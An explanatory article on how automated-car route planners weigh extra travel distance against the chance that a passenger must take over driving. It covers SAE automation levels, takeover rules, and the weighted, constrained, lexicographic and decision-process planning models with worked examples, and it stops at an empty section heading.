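# Choosing routes for automated cars: travel distance against the likelihood that a passenger must drive

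## Takeovers, and how the choice of route changes their likelihood

An automated car can drive itself only on some roads and in some conditions. Otherwise, a passenger may have to drive. This change of control is called a takeover, or a handover when described from the system's side. Because the limits of the automation depend on the road, the weather and the traffic, the choice of route affects how likely a takeover is. A route planner can favour roads that the car handles well, but this usually makes the trip longer.

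Take a commuter on a November morning whose car can drive itself on most roads in clear weather. The direct road to work is 24 km long and takes 25 minutes. It passes through roadworks with no lane markings, where the commuter will certainly have to drive for about 3 minutes. It then follows a river, with an even chance of fog thick enough to require another 6 minutes of manual driving. The other route goes by motorway. It is 40 km long and takes 30 minutes, and the car can drive all the way. An ordinary navigation app would pick the direct road. A commuter with a report to finish might well prefer the motorway. (The figures are invented, but they are enough to work with.)

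### Who must watch and who must act

The kind of automation determines whether a takeover is required or optional. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), which engineers usually call SAE J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment rather than to the car, so one car may operate at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on a motorway.

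| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the automation reaches a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person (no sustained automation) |
| 1 | Person and system share the work | Person | Person, at once |
| 2 | System | Person | Person, at once |
| 3 | System | System | Person, after a request |
| 4 | System | System | System; a person may drive if the car allows it |
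| 5 | System | System | System, on any road a person could drive |

Up to Level 2, the person in the driving seat is a driver, not a passenger, for the whole trip, and is negligent if they stop watching the road. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes a Mercedes system that can drive through city streets from starting point to destination but is still Level 2, because the driver has to supervise it directly.

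In Level 3, or conditional automation, the passenger may look away from the road but must drive when the system prompts them to. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that General Motors will introduce an "eyes-off" system on the Escalade IQ before extending it to other models. Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

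At Level 4, nobody's safety depends on the passenger's response. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that at Level 3 a person must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety", and at Level 4 only "in order to reach your destination". The same 16 km detour therefore avoids a moment in a Level 3 car when safety depends on someone who was reading a minute earlier, while in a Level 4 car it spares the passenger from having to drive or wait at the roadside.

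### Where the automation works

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including types of road, places, speeds, weather, time of day and traffic. Some of these conditions are fixed features of the road, which a planner can look up years in advance. For example, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane without supervision, allows a driver to activate the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Other conditions can change from hour to hour. The same rules require the car to adapt its speed to bad weather, so light fog may only slow it down, while thick fog ends automated driving.

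Even the most capable systems have difficulty with roadworks. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Waymo withdrew its driverless taxis from freeways in 2026 because they had entered construction zones.

For many cars, no route avoids manual driving. ISO and SAE use the term "sub-trip feature" for automation that needs a human driver for at least part of every trip. Their example is a Level 3 system that drives in freeway traffic jams. A person drives to the freeway, again when the traffic clears, and after the exit. With such a car, the planner can change only the number of takeovers and how long the manual stretches last.

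### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, while its passenger watches a film. A takeover begins when the system detects a limit to what it can handle. For example, its map may show that the route leaves the motorway soon, or its cameras may lose the lane markings.

The system then issues a takeover request. United Nations rules require a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. They also require the film on the car's own screen to stop. The car meanwhile keeps driving itself, though it may slow down.

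The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the car can no longer drive itself. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that the budget depends on distance and speed. If the lane markings end 210 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 metres per second has 7 seconds, and at half that speed it has 14.

After the request, the passenger has to stop watching the film, look at the road, work out what is happening and act. Some researchers treat this phase as over when the passenger's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer to end it at the first conscious input, which studies usually detect as a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The takeover time is the interval from the request to that input, and its many measurements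 vary widely. The rest of the time budget is the margin for dealing with the situation. Liang and colleagues propose that designers set the budget by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer.

If nobody responds, the warnings must intensify within 4 seconds of the request. From 10 seconds after the request, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². A car that can change lanes by itself may reach the hard shoulder; otherwise it stops in its lane. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

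When an event is known in advance, such as an exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop in time if the passenger never reacts. At 30 metres per second, waiting 10 seconds uses up 300 metres, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 112. A car that holds its speed while it waits must therefore make its request at least 412 metres before the exit. If the sensors discover a limit only 210 metres ahead, the car cannot give that much warning. This is one reason a route with one scheduled takeover may be preferable to a route with a small chance of a sudden one.

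### Foreseeable, sudden and voluntary takeovers

The United Nations regulation distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event, such as leaving the motorway, can be known when the driver activates the system. Its examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck.

A route planner would classify takeovers differently. If the highway authority publishes its roadworks, the planner can treat them much like a motorway exit, as a takeover at a known place. Fog is partly predictable, so the planner can give it a probability. Nobody can forecast a fallen load, so the planner can at best use an average rate per kilometre, and this risk grows with the length of the route. Suppose sudden obstacles force one takeover per 1,000 km on any road. The risk from this cause is then about 2.4% on the commuter's direct road and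 about 4% on the longer motorway route. A detour reduces takeovers only if it avoids more of them than its extra kilometres add.

People also take over when the system has not requested it. Most research concerns requested takeovers, according to the literature review in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), but voluntary ones can be very common at lower levels of automation. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent Porsche employees a car for a week of commuting. Its Level 1 system controlled speed, using map data to slow down for curves and roundabouts. Whenever the drivers intervened, they recorded a voice note giving their reason. The usable data, from 17 people and 165 drives, included 3,335 interventions, or about 20 per drive of 26 km.

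Some interventions were unavoidable, because the system did not respond to red lights or give way to other traffic. Others corrected wrong map or sensor data. The largest group came from driver preference, when the system was working as designed but the driver wanted to take the bend faster. All 17 drivers agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less often. The count of 20 is a poor guide to Level 3, since it includes changes to the set speed and comes from drivers who had to watch the road anyway. The reasons for intervening are more applicable to Level 3, so a winding road may lead to takeovers that a list of system limits would not predict.

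How often takeovers occur also depends on who is in the car. In the route-planning example in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), a car meets a crossing pedestrian, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck, and a driver with little trust in the automation is more likely to take the wheel. That trust changes with each incident, so the probability of a voluntary takeover on the same road can differ between two people, or for one person at different times.

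### The road network as a graph

ISO and SAE include steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres in the driving task, but exclude "strategic" decisions about where and when to travel, such as the choice of route. So a car's automation level does not indicate how its planner picks roads, and a carmaker could change the planner without changing the driving system.

Planners represent the road network as a graph. In the usual form, which *Efficient Fastest-Path Computations in Road Maps* (2018) sets out, each junction is a point (a vertex) and each stretch of road between junctions is a line (an edge) with a weight. A one-way street is an edge in one direction only. The planner looks for the route whose edges have the lowest total weight. If the weight is length, this is the shortest route. If the weight is length divided by the highest possible speed, it is the fastest route.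 An ordinary planner minimises roughly this travel time, and it counts a minute the same whether the passenger is reading or has to drive.

Adding takeovers to this model requires little change. An edge can carry several costs, such as travel time and distance in *Fast Exact Shortest Path and Distance Queries on Road Networks* (2015), and takeover probability can be another. Junctions are harder to model. A car may manage a right turn at a crossroads but need help with a left turn across traffic, so the cost must be assigned to the turn rather than to either road. *GenMRP* (2026), a framework for commercial navigation, does this by representing each road as a vertex and each turn from one road into the next as an edge with its own cost.

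The graph does not show how much extra distance a lower takeover probability is worth. The commuter's direct road brings 1.52 takeovers on average: one for the roadworks, 0.5 for the fog and 0.02 for sudden obstacles. The motorway brings 0.04. The detour therefore adds 16 km and avoids about 1.5 takeovers, which is nearly 11 km for each takeover avoided. Some people would accept that and others would not, and mathematical models of route choice differ mainly in how a person specifies this trade-off.

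### Three quantities a planner might minimise

The answer also depends on what exactly the planner is trying to reduce. The chance of any takeover is the probability that the passenger has to drive at least once. The expected number of takeovers is the average count over many such trips. Manual driving time is the average number of minutes at the wheel. They sound like three measures of one thing, but they can favour three different roads:

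| Road | What may happen | Chance of any takeover | Expected number | Expected manual minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road | 30% chance of fog, in four patches of 3 minutes each | **30%** | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| River road | 50% chance of a diversion with 16 minutes of manual driving | 50% | **0.5** | 8 |
| Ring road | Certain roadworks, 2 minutes | 100% | 1 | **2** |

The hill road is the best choice for a passenger who wants no interruptions at all, but the worst for one who minds each interruption equally. On the ring road a takeover is certain, but the passenger has to do the least driving.

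The quantities also differ in their arithmetic. Expected numbers and expected minutes simply add up along a route, as distance does. Probabilities do not. If the segments of a route have takeover probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and are independent of one another, the chance of at least one takeover is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If takeovers on different segments are independent, a planner can minimize the probability of at least one takeover by giving each segment the weight −ln(1 − p), where p is the segment's takeover probability, and choosing the route with the smallest sum. But takeovers are often not independent. On the hill road, each of the four fog patches requires a takeover with probability 0.3, so assuming independence gives a 76% chance of at least one takeover. The actual chance is 30%, because the fog is either in all four patches or in none. The expected number of takeovers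 is 1.2 in both cases.

The chance of at least one takeover has another weakness as a measure, because once one takeover is certain, the risk of others no longer affects it. The roadworks make a takeover certain on the commuter's direct road, so its score would stay at 100% even if the fog cleared. For a car that drives itself only on motorways, every route that ends in a town scores 100%, so the measure cannot be used to choose between them. A planner for such a car has to count takeovers or minutes of manual driving, or consider only unplanned takeovers.

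None of the three records when a takeover happens, which may matter a good deal to passengers. In a simulator study cited in *The effects of displaying availability sections of an automated driving function*, people watched videos for about 18 minutes at a time but used their phones for only about 2 minutes. One takeover in the middle of a half-hour trip would therefore disrupt watching a video much more than sending messages. Drewitz and colleagues address this problem in one of their test cases, where the car detects that its occupant is working and adjusts the route to help them finish before automated driving ends.

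## Mathematical models that weigh travel time against manual driving

Planners can combine distance and takeover probability in several ways, and the method can change which route wins. Three invented routes to the same destination show the differences:

| Route | Length | Where a takeover may occur | Chance of at least one takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 km | Three segments, probability 0.1 each | 0.271 |
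| B | 26 km | Three segments, probability 0.02 each | 0.059 |
| C | 24 km | One segment, probability 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last column assumes that takeovers on different segments are independent, so the figure for route A is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

All three routes are Pareto optimal, meaning no other route is better in one respect without being worse in the other. A planner could list every such route and let the passenger choose, but Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that a very large set of options may be hard to present. Most planning models therefore need a rule that picks one route.

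### Weights, limits and priorities

A weighted sum converts takeovers into kilometres. The planner gives each route the cost

distance + w × takeover probability,

where w is the number of extra kilometres the passenger would accept to avoid a certain takeover. Route B is 6 km longer than route A and lowers the takeover probability by 0.212, so it costs less once w exceeds 6 / 0.212, or about 28 km. That may sound like a lot for a 20 km trip, but the passenger actually drives only 6 km further, in return for avoiding about a fifth of a takeover.

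No value of w selects route C. Its weighted sum is lower than route B's only if w is below about 22 km, and lower than route A's only if w is above about 33 km. On a graph of distance against takeover probability, a weighted sum can select a route only if a straight line can pass through it with no other route below the line. At a probability of 0.15, the line from A to B is at 23.4 km, and route C is just above it at 24 km.

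Yet a passenger could reasonably want route C, which cuts the chance of a takeover almost in half for 4 km of extra driving. One way to get it is to ask for the shortest route with a takeover probability of at most 0.2. This limit rules out route A, and route C is shorter than route B. Minimising one quantity while limiting the other is called constrained planning.

Lexicographic planning ranks the goals by priority. If distance comes first, the planner picks route A, and it compares takeover probabilities only when routes are exactly the same length. Such ties almost never occur, so the method needs slack, which is how much of the higher-priority goal the planner may give up. With 5 km of slack, any route of up to 25 km qualifies. Routes A and C both qualify, and the planner picks C because it has the lower takeover probability.

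| Rule | Setting | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w = 20 km | A |
| Weighted sum | w = 40 km | B |
| Shortest route within a probability limit | At most 0.3 | A |
| Shortest route within a probability limit | At most 0.2 | C |
| Shortest route within a probability limit | At most 0.1 | B |
| Shortest route within a probability limit | At most 0.05 | None |
| Distance first, then takeover probability | Slack of 3 km | A |
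| Distance first, then takeover probability | Slack of 5 km | C |
| Distance first, then takeover probability | Slack of 7 km | B |
| Takeover probability first, then distance | No slack | B |
| Takeover probability first, then distance | Slack of 0.1 | C |

A limit of 0.05 leaves the planner with no route. Slack avoids this problem because the planner measures it from the best route available, so at least one route always qualifies. Miura and colleagues argue that slack is easier to specify when a designer has no clear budget, while a weighted sum suits a designer who knows the exact trade-off. They add that the right weights are hard to find and that poor ones can lead to unexpected behaviour.

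### From segments to whole trips

A real planner must build routes from thousands of road segments. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, extends routes one road at a time and keeps only the lowest-weight route to each junction. This works when a route's weight is the sum of its segments' weights.

The weights −ln(1 − p) from the previous section meet this condition, because logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum. Each risky segment has a weight of 0.105 on route A and 0.020 on route B. The totals are 0.316 for route A, 0.061 for route B and 0.163 for route C. Route B has the smallest total, so it has the best chance of a trip without a takeover, e^(−0.061) = 0.941.

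The logarithm also keeps the result the same however the map divides a road. *Lane-Level Route Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jones, Haas-Heger and van den Berg, 2023) uses this property for a related problem, the chance that a car manages to change lanes within a given distance. The paper shows that only formulas of the form 1 − exp(−αℓ) have the property, where ℓ is the length of the lane section and α is the rate of successful lane changes per unit of length. The same formula fits takeovers that occur at a steady rate per kilometre. If a 4 km segment has a takeover probability of 0.1, each half has a probability of 0.0513. Assigning 0.05 to each half would slightly lower the road's estimated risk.

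The measure used to compare routes A and B, distance plus a weighted trip probability, does not add up in this way. Suppose w is 30 km and the last part of a trip offers a choice between a segment with a takeover probability of 0.1 and a 2.5 km detour around it. If the earlier roads carry no risk, the segment adds 0.1 to the trip probability, which counts as 3 km, so the detour is better. If the earlier roads already carry a probability of 0.271, the segment adds only 0.729 × 0.1 = 0.073, because it matters only on trips that have not yet had a takeover. That counts as 2.2 km, so the segment is better.

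The best way to finish the trip therefore depends on how it began, so Dijkstra's algorithm may discard the first part of the best route. A planner can avoid this by tracking the risk accumulated so far, though this takes more computation. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this for a different non-additive cost, the highest single cost along the way, by storing the highest value so far alongside the current position. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an approximate method for a broad class of smooth nonlinear preferences and found that its policies can be substantially better than those of simpler methods.

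An easier approach is to weigh a quantity that can be summed along a route, such as the expected number of takeovers. Route A has 0.3 expected takeovers and route B has 0.06, so route B becomes the best choice once each takeover is counted as more than 25 km of travel, and route C is still never the best choice.

As on the hill road, these figures change if takeovers on different segments share a cause. If one bank of fog covers either all three risky segments of route A or none of them, the chance of a takeover on that route is 0.1. Route A is then better than route C in both respects, and route B is the best choice only if w exceeds about 146 km. If the cause is instead a road crew that works on only one segment at a time, the chance is 0.3, although the probability for each segment is still 0.1.

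### Changing the route on the way

Fog on the first segment is also a warning about the next two, and a car that meets it could still turn off. To plan for this, researchers use a Markov decision process, a model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. It has four parts:

- states, which describe the situation, such as the car's position and whether there is fog
- actions, such as taking a particular road at a junction
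- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action
- a cost (or a reward) for each transition.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. Unlike a route, a policy covers what to do after each possible event.

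The central calculation is the Bellman equation. If V(s) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the destination from state s, then

V(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [c(s, a, s′) + V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the transition probability and c is the cost of the transition. In words, the best action has the lowest average of its immediate cost and the cost of everything that follows.

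On route A, the bank of fog is present with probability 0.1. Suppose that 6 km into the trip, just after the first risky segment, a side road avoids the other two risky segments but adds 5 km, and that each takeover counts as 25 km.

1. At the junction in fog, carrying on costs 14 km plus two takeovers, or 64 km. The side road costs 19 km.
2. At the junction in clear weather, carrying on costs 14 km and the side road 19 km.
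3. From the start, the best policy costs 6 + 0.1 × (25 + 19) + 0.9 × 14 = 23 km.

Staying on route A whatever happens comes to 27.5 km, and so does route B. The flexible policy has a lower total because it takes the detour only in fog.

Computers often solve such problems by value iteration, which starts with a guess for every V(s) and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Jones and colleagues at the robotics company Nuro note that the running time of such general methods grows at least with the square of the number of states. For their lane-change problem, they found a much faster method that resembles Dijkstra's algorithm and needs only one pass. It works only if the best action never leads to a state with a higher remaining cost than the current one. Their model meets this condition as long as the penalty for forcing a lane change is not too large. A takeover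 model could easily violate it, since an unanswered takeover request may leave the car at the roadside with a longer expected time to its destination than before.

### A planner whose priorities change with tiredness

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, applied this kind of model to the choice between fast roads and roads where the car can drive itself. They used street maps from OpenStreetMap to build a decision process with two quantities to minimize, travel time and fatigue.

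A state in the model consists of the previous and current junctions, whether the driver is tired, and whether the automation is on. The pair of junctions gives the car's direction of travel. At each junction, the planner chooses the next road and, if that road allows it, whether to switch on the automation. The model allows automation only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), as a stand-in for main roads and highways.

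An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each transition. This is a fast rate for city streets, since a driver who set out attentive is more likely than not to be tired after seven junctions.

The time cost is the number of seconds spent on each road, plus 5 seconds for traffic lights, turning or slow traffic. The fatigue cost is also proportional to time when a tired driver is driving manually, and is a very small constant otherwise.

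The order of priorities depends on the driver's state. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, but the planner may use up to 10 seconds of slack to reach roads suited to automation. When the driver is tired, fatigue comes first. In the policy Wray and colleagues show for the streets north of Boston Common, an attentive driver gets a more direct route, while a tired driver gets a longer one on which the car can drive itself.

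An attentive driver's expected trip may grow by at most 10 seconds, but for a tired driver the intended slack on fatigue is zero, so almost nothing limits the length of a detour that avoids a few seconds of manual driving. Under this rule, route B would beat route A even if route B were 260 km long. A practical planner would need some slack on fatigue as well, or a limit on travel time.

Wray and colleagues also prove that no weighted sum of the objectives can produce some of their model's policies. Their example has four states, each with two actions, "stay" and "leave". The lexicographic solution is to stay in all four. A weighted sum gives this result in one pair of states only if the first objective has a weight of exactly one third, and in the other pair only if that weight is exactly two thirds, so no single weight works for all four states.

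The slack in this example is zero, so the result comes entirely from the change of priorities between states. The proof covers only a single set of weights used in every state, so it does not rule out that separate sets for attentive and tired drivers would work.

When priorities differ between states, the best policy is less clear because the plans for attentive and tired driving affect each other. The method's solution is provably a Nash equilibrium, which means that changing the actions in only one group of states cannot improve that group's results. Changing both plans together might still help, so the solution is not guaranteed to be the best overall. The proof that the method settles on one answer also assumes, roughly, that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. This assumption fits well when a driver can only become more tired, because the planner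 can solve the tired states first.

The computation was practical only for small areas. The table gives run times in seconds for parts of ten cities, on a 2015 laptop:

| City | States | Weighted sum | Lexicographic, ordinary processor | Lexicographic, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Denver | 616 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Baltimore | 676 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
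| Pittsburgh | 864 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 7.9 |
| Seattle | 1,168 | 29.2 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,235.8 | 4,685.7 | 159.4 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 118.7 | 273.5 | 37.8 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,595.5 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 |
| New York City | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

On a CPU, lexicographic planning took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. Using a GPU cut the planning time for the New York map from four and a half hours to under nine minutes. Each stretch of road needs four states in each direction, one for every combination of tiredness and automation, so the New York map covered only about 900 directed stretches.

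The researchers computed these policies without having anyone drive or rate a route, and they chose the tiredness rate, the costs and the slack themselves. The policies show that the planner follows the priorities it was given, but they are not evidence that drivers would accept the detours or be safer on them. The model also treats the change of control as instant and without penalty, so a policy could switch between manual and automated driving at every junction.

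### How much slack each turn may use

A slack of 10 seconds applies to the whole trip, but value iteration chooses one action at a time. Wray and colleagues therefore divide the slack among the actions. If δ is the slack for the trip, an action may be worse than the best one by at most

η = (1 − γ)δ.

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the model multiplies costs for each further step into the future. Even if every action on an endless trip uses its full allowance η, the total loss is η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ, so the trip never exceeds its slack δ.

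Because of this guarantee, most trips cannot use the slack they have. With γ = 0.9, a slack of 10 seconds allows each action only 1 second, so a detour that adds 8 seconds at a single junction is forbidden. Likewise, a slack of 5 km allows only 0.5 km per action, but choosing route C over route A adds about 4 km at the fork where they part. The planner therefore stays on route A, although route C is within the limit for the trip. Wray and colleagues call their bound a worst-case guarantee and say that designers can relax it, but the trip is then no longer guaranteed to stay within its slack.

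Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein re-examined the rule later in 2015. Miura and colleagues report that the three showed its results can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and proposed applying the slack to the trip as a whole. This turns lexicographic planning with slack into a series of constrained problems. The planner first finds the lowest possible expected cost for the top priority and adds the slack to set a limit. It then minimises the next priority's cost while keeping the first within that limit. Each further priority adds another limit.

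Miura and colleagues made this approach faster with a search that examines only the states likely to matter. In one test, they planned a hybrid car's route and petrol engine use between Amherst and Northampton in Massachusetts, with travel time as the top priority. A version of the search took 67 seconds and generated 2,647 states, while the earlier method took 195 seconds and covered all 34,777. In a search-and-rescue test, the 2015 rule produced sudden jumps in the results as they increased the slack, while the new method gave a smoother trade-off. On one simulated racetrack, however, the old rule's results for the lower priorities were not much worse, even though it failed to give up any time for them.

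When slack applies to the whole trip, the best policy may choose between routes at random. Miura and colleagues give a small example in which a planner with a slack of 0.3 does best by taking the slower path with probability 0.3. In the three-route example, a planner with 5 km of slack could take route B on five trips out of six and route A on the sixth. The average distance would be 25 km and the average takeover probability 0.094, well below route C's 0.15. Even a takeover limit of 0.2 no longer favours route C, because taking route B on one trip in three and route A on the other two meets the limit on average, with an average distance of only 22 km.

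So route C is the right answer only if the limit applies to every trip. This reading seems more natural for a passenger who has a report to finish today and gains nothing from a low monthly average. It is also harder to compute, because finding the best policy that makes no random choices is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

### When the car is unsure whether the driver is tired

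The 2015 planner always has correct information about whether the driver is tired, while a real car has to infer this from cameras or other sensors. Wray and Zilberstein (2015) added this uncertainty in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner cannot observe the full state and works with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In their model, the car's position is known, but the driver monitor is correct only 75% of the time.

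The planner updates its belief after each reading. Suppose it puts the chance that the driver is tired at 0.2. During the next move an attentive driver may become tired, which raises the figure to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the monitor then reports "tired", the new belief is

(0.75 × 0.28) / (0.75 × 0.28 + 0.25 × 0.72) = 0.54.

A single doubtful reading of "tired" leaves the driver's state uncertain, but a second at the next junction raises the probability that the driver is tired to 0.81. Wray and Zilberstein map their policies for part of Boston at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so two readings are enough to move a driver from the first map to the second.

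In this version, the priorities no longer change. Travel time always comes first, and the second goal is to use the automation when it is available and to avoid manual driving by a tired person. The second goal therefore relies on slack to affect the route. Without slack, the authors note, exact ties in travel time would be so rare that the planner would usually ignore the second goal.

Beliefs make the problem much harder to solve because there are infinitely many of them. The method calculates values only at a sample of beliefs, which makes the answer approximate and reduces the slack that each action can safely use. The Boston map, with 2,228 states, took about 40 minutes to solve on a graphics processor. Expected travel times in the ten test cities ranged from 56 to 168 seconds, so these were trips of a few blocks.

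*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* uses a POMDP in which the hidden quantity the planner estimates is the person's trust in the car rather than their tiredness.

### When the driver may not respond

A planner that relies on a takeover also needs a plan in case the takeover fails. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) splits the problem into two levels. The upper level plans the route, and the lower level plans the takeover second by second.

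The lower level is a POMDP whose state includes the time remaining, the last message to the driver and the driver's condition, which the car can observe only through imperfect sensors. At each step the system can send a message or abandon the attempt and pull over. The messages become more insistent as time runs out, but each one also adds to the driver's annoyance, which counts against starting with the loudest alarm.

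Solving this problem gives the probability that the driver will be in control at the end, which the route planner uses as a transition probability. The car may drive only on roads it can handle, but the model assumes that the person can drive on all of them. If the car reaches a road it cannot handle and the driver has not taken over, the trip ends there. In this model, a system is "strong" if its best policy guarantees that someone able to drive is always in control.

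This changes how the routes compare. Suppose one takeover request in 50 goes unanswered. The car would stop at the roadside on about 6 in 1,000 trips on route A, which has 0.3 expected takeovers per trip, and on about 1 in 1,000 on route B. A planner could penalize these stops far more heavily than ordinary takeovers. It could also prefer a road where the car can request a takeover early over one where the driver has only a few seconds to respond.

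In the full version of the paper, Wray and colleagues tested the combined model on road data from ten cities and showed that it meets their safety requirements. This guarantee depends on the assumption, stated in the extended abstract, that the car can always abandon the attempt safely by pulling over. That may not be true on a bridge or in a tunnel without a hard shoulder.

### Learning where the car needs help

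All of these models need to know in advance which roads the car can handle. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let the system find out from the reactions of the person responsible for it. For every situation, their planner chooses an action and one of four degrees of autonomy, which differ from the SAE levels:

| Degree of autonomy | What the person does | What the system can learn from |
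|---|---|---|
| None | Performs the action manually | – |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and intervenes if necessary | An override, or none |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | – |

The planner minimises the total cost of the trip, including the cost of human help. It starts with a rough estimate of how often the person will approve or override each action, and improves the estimate with every response. It may not try a forbidden degree of autonomy without the person's permission, a rule called gated exploration.

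One simulation modeled a car stuck behind a parked vehicle or a slow tractor on a road with one lane in each direction. To pass, the car had to edge into the oncoming lane, where it might not see approaching traffic at first, and another car might close the gap behind it. Before leaving its lane, the car had to ask for approval or hand over the driving. Once in the oncoming lane, it could no longer stop and wait for an answer, so it either continued under supervision or handed over the driving.

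The system learned the most efficient suitable degree of autonomy in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 responses, most of them in the first 20 attempts. It had rarely or never visited the remaining states. It passed obstacles without any supervision by the end. By design, it did not treat approval with an oncoming car far away as approval at another distance, but it applied what it learned on one single-lane road to others.

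Their other test is closer to route planning. A simulated delivery robot crossed a campus with doors and pedestrian crossings. Some crossings had poor visibility, which the robot's model did not include. The robot could learn from human feedback alone to go around a car park instead of using those crossings. When it repeated a single delivery, it requested approval for 46% of its actions in the first run and for none by the 150th.

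Both tests were simulations. The theory assumes that the person reacts consistently and that their standards eventually stop changing. The method also learns what the person permits, which may differ from what the car can do. If the supervisor is overcautious, a capable car would keep requesting help, and the planner would send it on unnecessary detours.

### Toward commercial planners

*Learning in Lane-Level Route Planner* (Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, 2022), a patent application by Nissan and the University of Massachusetts, describes a planner that uses several of these ideas. It balances travel time against goals such as comfort and the car's competence on each road or lane. It can also plan where control passes between the automation, the driver and a remote operator. Because the planner computes a policy, the car does not have to wait for a new route if traffic prevents it from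 reaching its exit. The application is not evidence that any car on sale uses this design.

The application arranges its goals in preference graphs, which are more flexible than a single list. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes a general model of this type, in which each link between two goals has its own slack. A planner could then add 5 minutes of travel time to avoid a takeover but only 1 minute for a smoother road. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) continues research on priorities that depend on the situation.

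The Nissan design gets its probabilities from data the cars collect. Each car records how long a stretch of road takes under manual and automated driving, with and without stops, and where people override the automation. A shared map can combine records from many vehicles, so a car can have an estimate for a road it has never driven.

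## Predicting where a car will need its driver

The takeover probabilities in the examples so far were invented. A real planner has to estimate one for each road or turn. It can use records of past takeovers, maps, or live information such as weather and roadworks.

### Learning from past takeovers

The most direct approach is to look at where people have had to drive before. GM Cruise's *Autonomous vehicle routing based upon risk of autonomous vehicle takeover* describes a planner that does this. GM Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company, and the patent comes from a 2021 application that continues one from 2019. The planner works in four steps:

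1. Cars record their takeovers. Each record has a label for the manoeuvre at the time: staying in lane, changing lanes, turning left or right, or standing still. Turns where the car must give way to other traffic, known as unprotected turns, can have their own labels.
2. A machine-learning model uses the records to estimate how likely a takeover is during each manoeuvre. It can also take into account the time of day, the weather and whether the junction has a traffic light, a stop sign or a yield sign.
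3. For a new trip, the planner lists the manoeuvres on each candidate route and gets a score for each one.
4. It uses the scores to adjust the edge weights, which start out as travel time or distance, and then runs a shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm.

The patent mentions both a weighted sum and a limit of 5 extra minutes per trip as ways to balance takeovers against travel time. If the scores are probabilities, adding them gives the expected number of takeovers.

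Because the model works with types of manoeuvre, it can score a junction that no car has visited. But it may give two left turns the same score even if a hedge hides the oncoming traffic at one of them. A related patent from the same company, *Autonomous vehicle routing based upon spatiotemporal factors* (2023), uses location as an input. That could account for the hedge's effect, but only after enough cars have passed it.

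Like Nissan's application, the patent is not evidence that the company used the planner or that its predictions were accurate.

### California's test records

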